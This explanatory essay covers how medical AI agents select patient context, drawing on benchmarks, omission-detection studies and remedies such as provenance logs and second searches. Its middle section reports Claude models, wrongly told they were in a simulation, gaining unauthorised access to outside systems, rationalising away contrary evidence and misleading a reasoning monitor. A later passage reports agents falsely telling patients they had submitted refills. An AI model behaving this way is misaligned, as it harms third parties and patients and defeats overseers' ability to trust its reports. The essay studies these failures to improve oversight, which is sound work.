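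The agents reliably recognised obvious emergencies but did worse when a patient with a complicated history asked for something routine. Many processed a refill or a change of pharmacy without asking about symptoms or considering the patient's other drugs. An agent could therefore miss that a patient on a common type of antidepressant was also taking a cough medicine that interacts dangerously with it. Claude Opus 4.8's questions and advice on urgency were at least adequate in 88% of conversations, compared with only 32% for the weakest models.

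The stronger models sometimes used the profile well. GPT-5.5, for example, declined to arrange a beta-blocker for a patient with asthma, in whom the drug can cause breathing problems. The four best models still scored 0.25 to 0.33 points lower, on a five-point scale, when patients wanted to update their details than when they had a health concern. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because the two language models that judged the conversations gave a 4 by default when a routine request left little to assess. This would lower the average for a model that often earned a 5 elsewhere. The judges were also about half a point stricter than clinicians on questioning and urgency, so the pass rates may be too low.

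A provenance log would show that these agents had received the medication list, but not whether they had taken it into account. Giving an adviser more of the record can make it less likely to use the relevant facts. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in 976 real pregnancies. When given only the facts needed for each decision, the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 79.1% correctly. Its score fell to 68.7% when it was given the patient's whole record up to that point, which contained the same facts.

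All 17 models did worse with the whole record, by 7.6 to 22.7 points, and their accuracy fell as the records got longer. By the time of a decision, the average record contained 479 laboratory tests and 25 clinical notes. The commercial models were all small, fast versions, so the performance of the strongest models of late 2026 may drop less.

### When the instructions contradict the evidence

An agent gets some of its context from people and finds the rest itself, and the two may conflict. A doctor might say that a patient has no allergies, and the agent might then find a note describing a reaction. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) documents a conflict of this kind in security tests where Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet,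 and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

The statement about the simulation was false. The models came across evidence against it as they worked, but some disregarded or misinterpreted that evidence and carried on. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing.

The investigation also shows how hard it is to supervise an agent through its own account of events. Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, because they kept writing that they were. After running experiments that changed the evidence available to the models, it concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what they wrote. One type of automated monitor made a similar mistake. It missed the most worrying incident after reading the model's reasoning and accepting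 that the environment was simulated.

Separate copies of that model were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when they saw individual pieces of the evidence without the earlier history. A fresh reader may therefore notice something that an agent has explained away, provided the reader doesn't start from the agent's explanation.

Medical agents may seldom behave like this. The models tested were doing security exercises that lasted many hours, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also found less biased reasoning in its newer models. But an agent in a clinic could easily face a similar situation, in which it can finish its task only by discounting a note that contradicts its instructions.

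When a doctor's statement conflicts with the record, the agent should not automatically trust either one. The doctor may know about an allergy test that isn't in the record yet, and the radiology experiment shows that documents can mislead too. It would be safer for the agent to present both statements with their dates and sources, and wait for a person to decide before it acts. Eminovic and colleagues similarly recommend flagging statements that conflict with another source and having a person confirm before the agent closes a task.

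### Why checkers and users miss what is absent

A hospital could have a second model check each answer for omissions, but models are poor at this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested it with 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. In 298 pairs, the researchers had removed a fact from one of the notes, and in the rest they had added or altered something. Eight versions of a checker scored each note against the transcript of the consultation. They gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of the pairs with an omission, where guessing would get 50%. (Ties counted as half.)

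In practice a checker gets one note and has no complete version to compare it with. In that situation, none of the eight checkers flagged incomplete notes reliably more often than complete ones. Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and using software to improve the prompt didn't produce a usable checker.

The researchers got better results by listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A second version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. For the most important facts, the detection rates rose to 39.7% and 58.9%. But when the note still mentioned the missing fact under another heading, the first version detected none of the omissions and the second detected only 7%.

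Checking an agent this way would probably be harder, because a patient's record can be far longer than the transcript of one consultation. A checker that receives only the agent's answer and the documents it cites can't make a full list of facts. In the allergy example, this checker would confirm all five citations.

Human reviewers may not have this weakness. The same paper cites a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only about a quarter to a third of either kind.

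Agents can prevent some omissions by asking the user questions, but people may then check the answer less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested this with 180 people making everyday choices, such as which flat to rent or which lock to buy. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant gave its recommendation, while the other half got the recommendation immediately. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements.

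| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the planted mistake | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered questions accepted more of the right answers, but also more of the flawed ones. The difference between the groups in how often they named the mistake could be due to chance. The evidence was clearer within the group that answered questions. They named 37% of the mistakes in parts of the decision that the assistant hadn't asked about, and 23% of those in parts that it had. For example, someone who had told the assistant they wanted to install the lock themselves got a recommendation for one they could install, but it would arrive a week after the deadline.

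The recommendations matched the preferences people had just given, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a tailored answer. Participants also didn't have to live with their choices, and people might check advice about their health more carefully. If the result applies to medicine, a patient would be least likely to notice a mistake about the subject the agent had just asked about.

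### What each remedy catches and costs

None of these studies compared the main remedies directly, but together they suggest what each could do.

| Remedy | Most likely to catch | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance log | Narrow searches, unopened matches, claimed actions that never happened | Documents the agent misjudged | Time to read it |
| Second independent search | Notes the first search didn't find | Notes that both searches are bad at finding | A second run of the agent |
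| Random audits | Frequent failings of the system | A rare but important note about one patient | Clinicians' time |
| Required sources | Foreseeable gaps, such as an unopened allergy list | Unforeseen facts and misread sources | Upkeep of the list, needless delays |
| Asking the patient | Facts nobody recorded, outdated entries | What the patient forgets, misunderstands or hides | The patient's time, perhaps less checking afterwards |

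Provenance logs are the obvious place to start because software can check parts of them automatically. In PatientAgentBench, some weaker agents told patients they had submitted a refill when they had never used the refill tool. Some Claude agents gave patients the wrong date for an appointment they had just booked. A simple program could catch both mistakes by comparing the agent's messages with the log.

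But people can't read the whole log. Among Scout's lighter users, the median was about 390,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task. A supervisor needs a short summary with details such as the search terms, the dates covered, and how many notes the agent found, opened and cited. The software that runs the searches should produce this summary, since an agent that wrote its own log could leave things out of that too. Duke's security review of Scout similarly required audit logs that others could verify independently.

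A second search is now cheap and quick. By September 2026, the median Scout task cost 9 cents, and over the first 11 months the median response took 40 seconds. If each search misses an important note 20% of the time, two fully independent searches will both miss it 4% of the time. But two searches by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent. If the second search misses 60% of the notes that the first one missed, both will miss an important note 12% of the time.

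Two searches can also provide a rough estimate of how much evidence exists, which the supervisor lacked in the allergy example. Suppose the first search finds eight relevant notes and the second finds six, with four notes found by both. The second search found half of the first one's notes, so it probably finds about half of all the relevant notes, which suggests a total of about 12. Together the searches found ten, so about two are still missing. If both searches tend to miss the same notes, the true total is higher.

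The second agent should use different search terms and shouldn't receive the first agent's conclusion, which could steer it. A different approach can find what the first one missed. In Anthropic's own investigation, the first review of about 141,000 test transcripts relied on a search by agents, which overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found the set later, while gathering material for an outside investigator, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

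Random audits can measure how often an agent makes serious omissions, though they do little to protect any one patient. If clinicians audit 300 randomly chosen answers and find no serious omission, the true rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% they would have found none only 5% of the time. They would have to search each patient's record themselves rather than just check the citations. At 20 minutes per answer, that would take 100 hours. When they find an error, they should also check the agent's other advice about the same patient. Xiang and colleagues found that most models were more likely to make a wrong decision if they had already made one for the same patient.

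Requiring an agent to consult certain sources is most useful when experts can predict what matters. A hospital could prevent an agent from advising on any prescription until it has opened the allergy list and the current medications. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends identifying such requirements before choosing what information to give a system, and separating those it must always meet from those that allow exceptions. The distinction matters because a strict requirement blocks legitimate cases that its writers didn't foresee, as the rule about completed tasks did in the radiology experiment.

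Instructions can also require an agent to ask certain questions or consider certain facts. After Vatanparvar and colleagues added principles for clinical screening and safety to one agent's instructions, the agent passed nearly 99% of conversations on every measure. They designed the instructions around failures on their own benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. But the result suggests developers can fix many cases where an agent fails to use information without waiting for a better model.

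Asking the patient is the only one of these remedies that can recover a fact nobody wrote down. The answer to "Have you taken amoxicillin since then?" might settle the conflict about the allergy in seconds. But the patient may be unconscious, or may not know that Augmentin, a common brand of antibiotic, contains amoxicillin. So the agent should compare the answer with the prescription history rather than replace one with the other.

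For most questions, a short log summary and a few required sources are probably enough. When a missed fact could cause serious harm, a second search and a question to the patient are worth the small extra effort. The hospital can then use audits to check whether it is requiring these extra steps in the right cases.

### Why agents may still select better than people

An agent can miss some facts and still be an improvement, because people who select facts for an adviser miss things too. Before the wider launch of Scout, Duke's hospitals ran a randomised trial in seven specialties, in which clinicians did tasks with and without it. Yeh and colleagues report that Scout cut the time per task by 37.6%. Evaluators who didn't know which answers had involved Scout rated the answers produced with it as more complete and at least about as accurate. A manual check of 187 of Scout's claims found nothing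 invented. Scout's developers work at Duke, so a trial elsewhere would be valuable, but the gain in completeness is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents generally leave out more than busy clinicians do.

Searching also seems to work better than giving a model the whole record. The most accurate method that Xiang and colleagues tried was an agent that first worked out what decision it faced and then looked for the relevant facts. The models had done very well when given only the necessary facts, but the researchers had picked those facts using the rule that determined the correct answer, which no doctor preparing a summary for an adviser would have.

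A doctor's suspicions influence which facts the doctor passes on. An agent can search the record without knowing those suspicions, although the notes may reveal them. A hospital can also run the agent again with different search terms and compare the results, which it can't easily do with a doctor who has already read the chart.

When an agent takes over gathering information, supervisors lose knowledge that was always incomplete. The person who supplied the facts knew what the adviser had received, but often didn't know what they had left out. The user who answered no to MYCIN's question about skin lesions probably didn't realise the answer might be misleading. If an agent had gathered the information instead, a supervisor with a good log could at least see which notes about the skin it had found but not opened.
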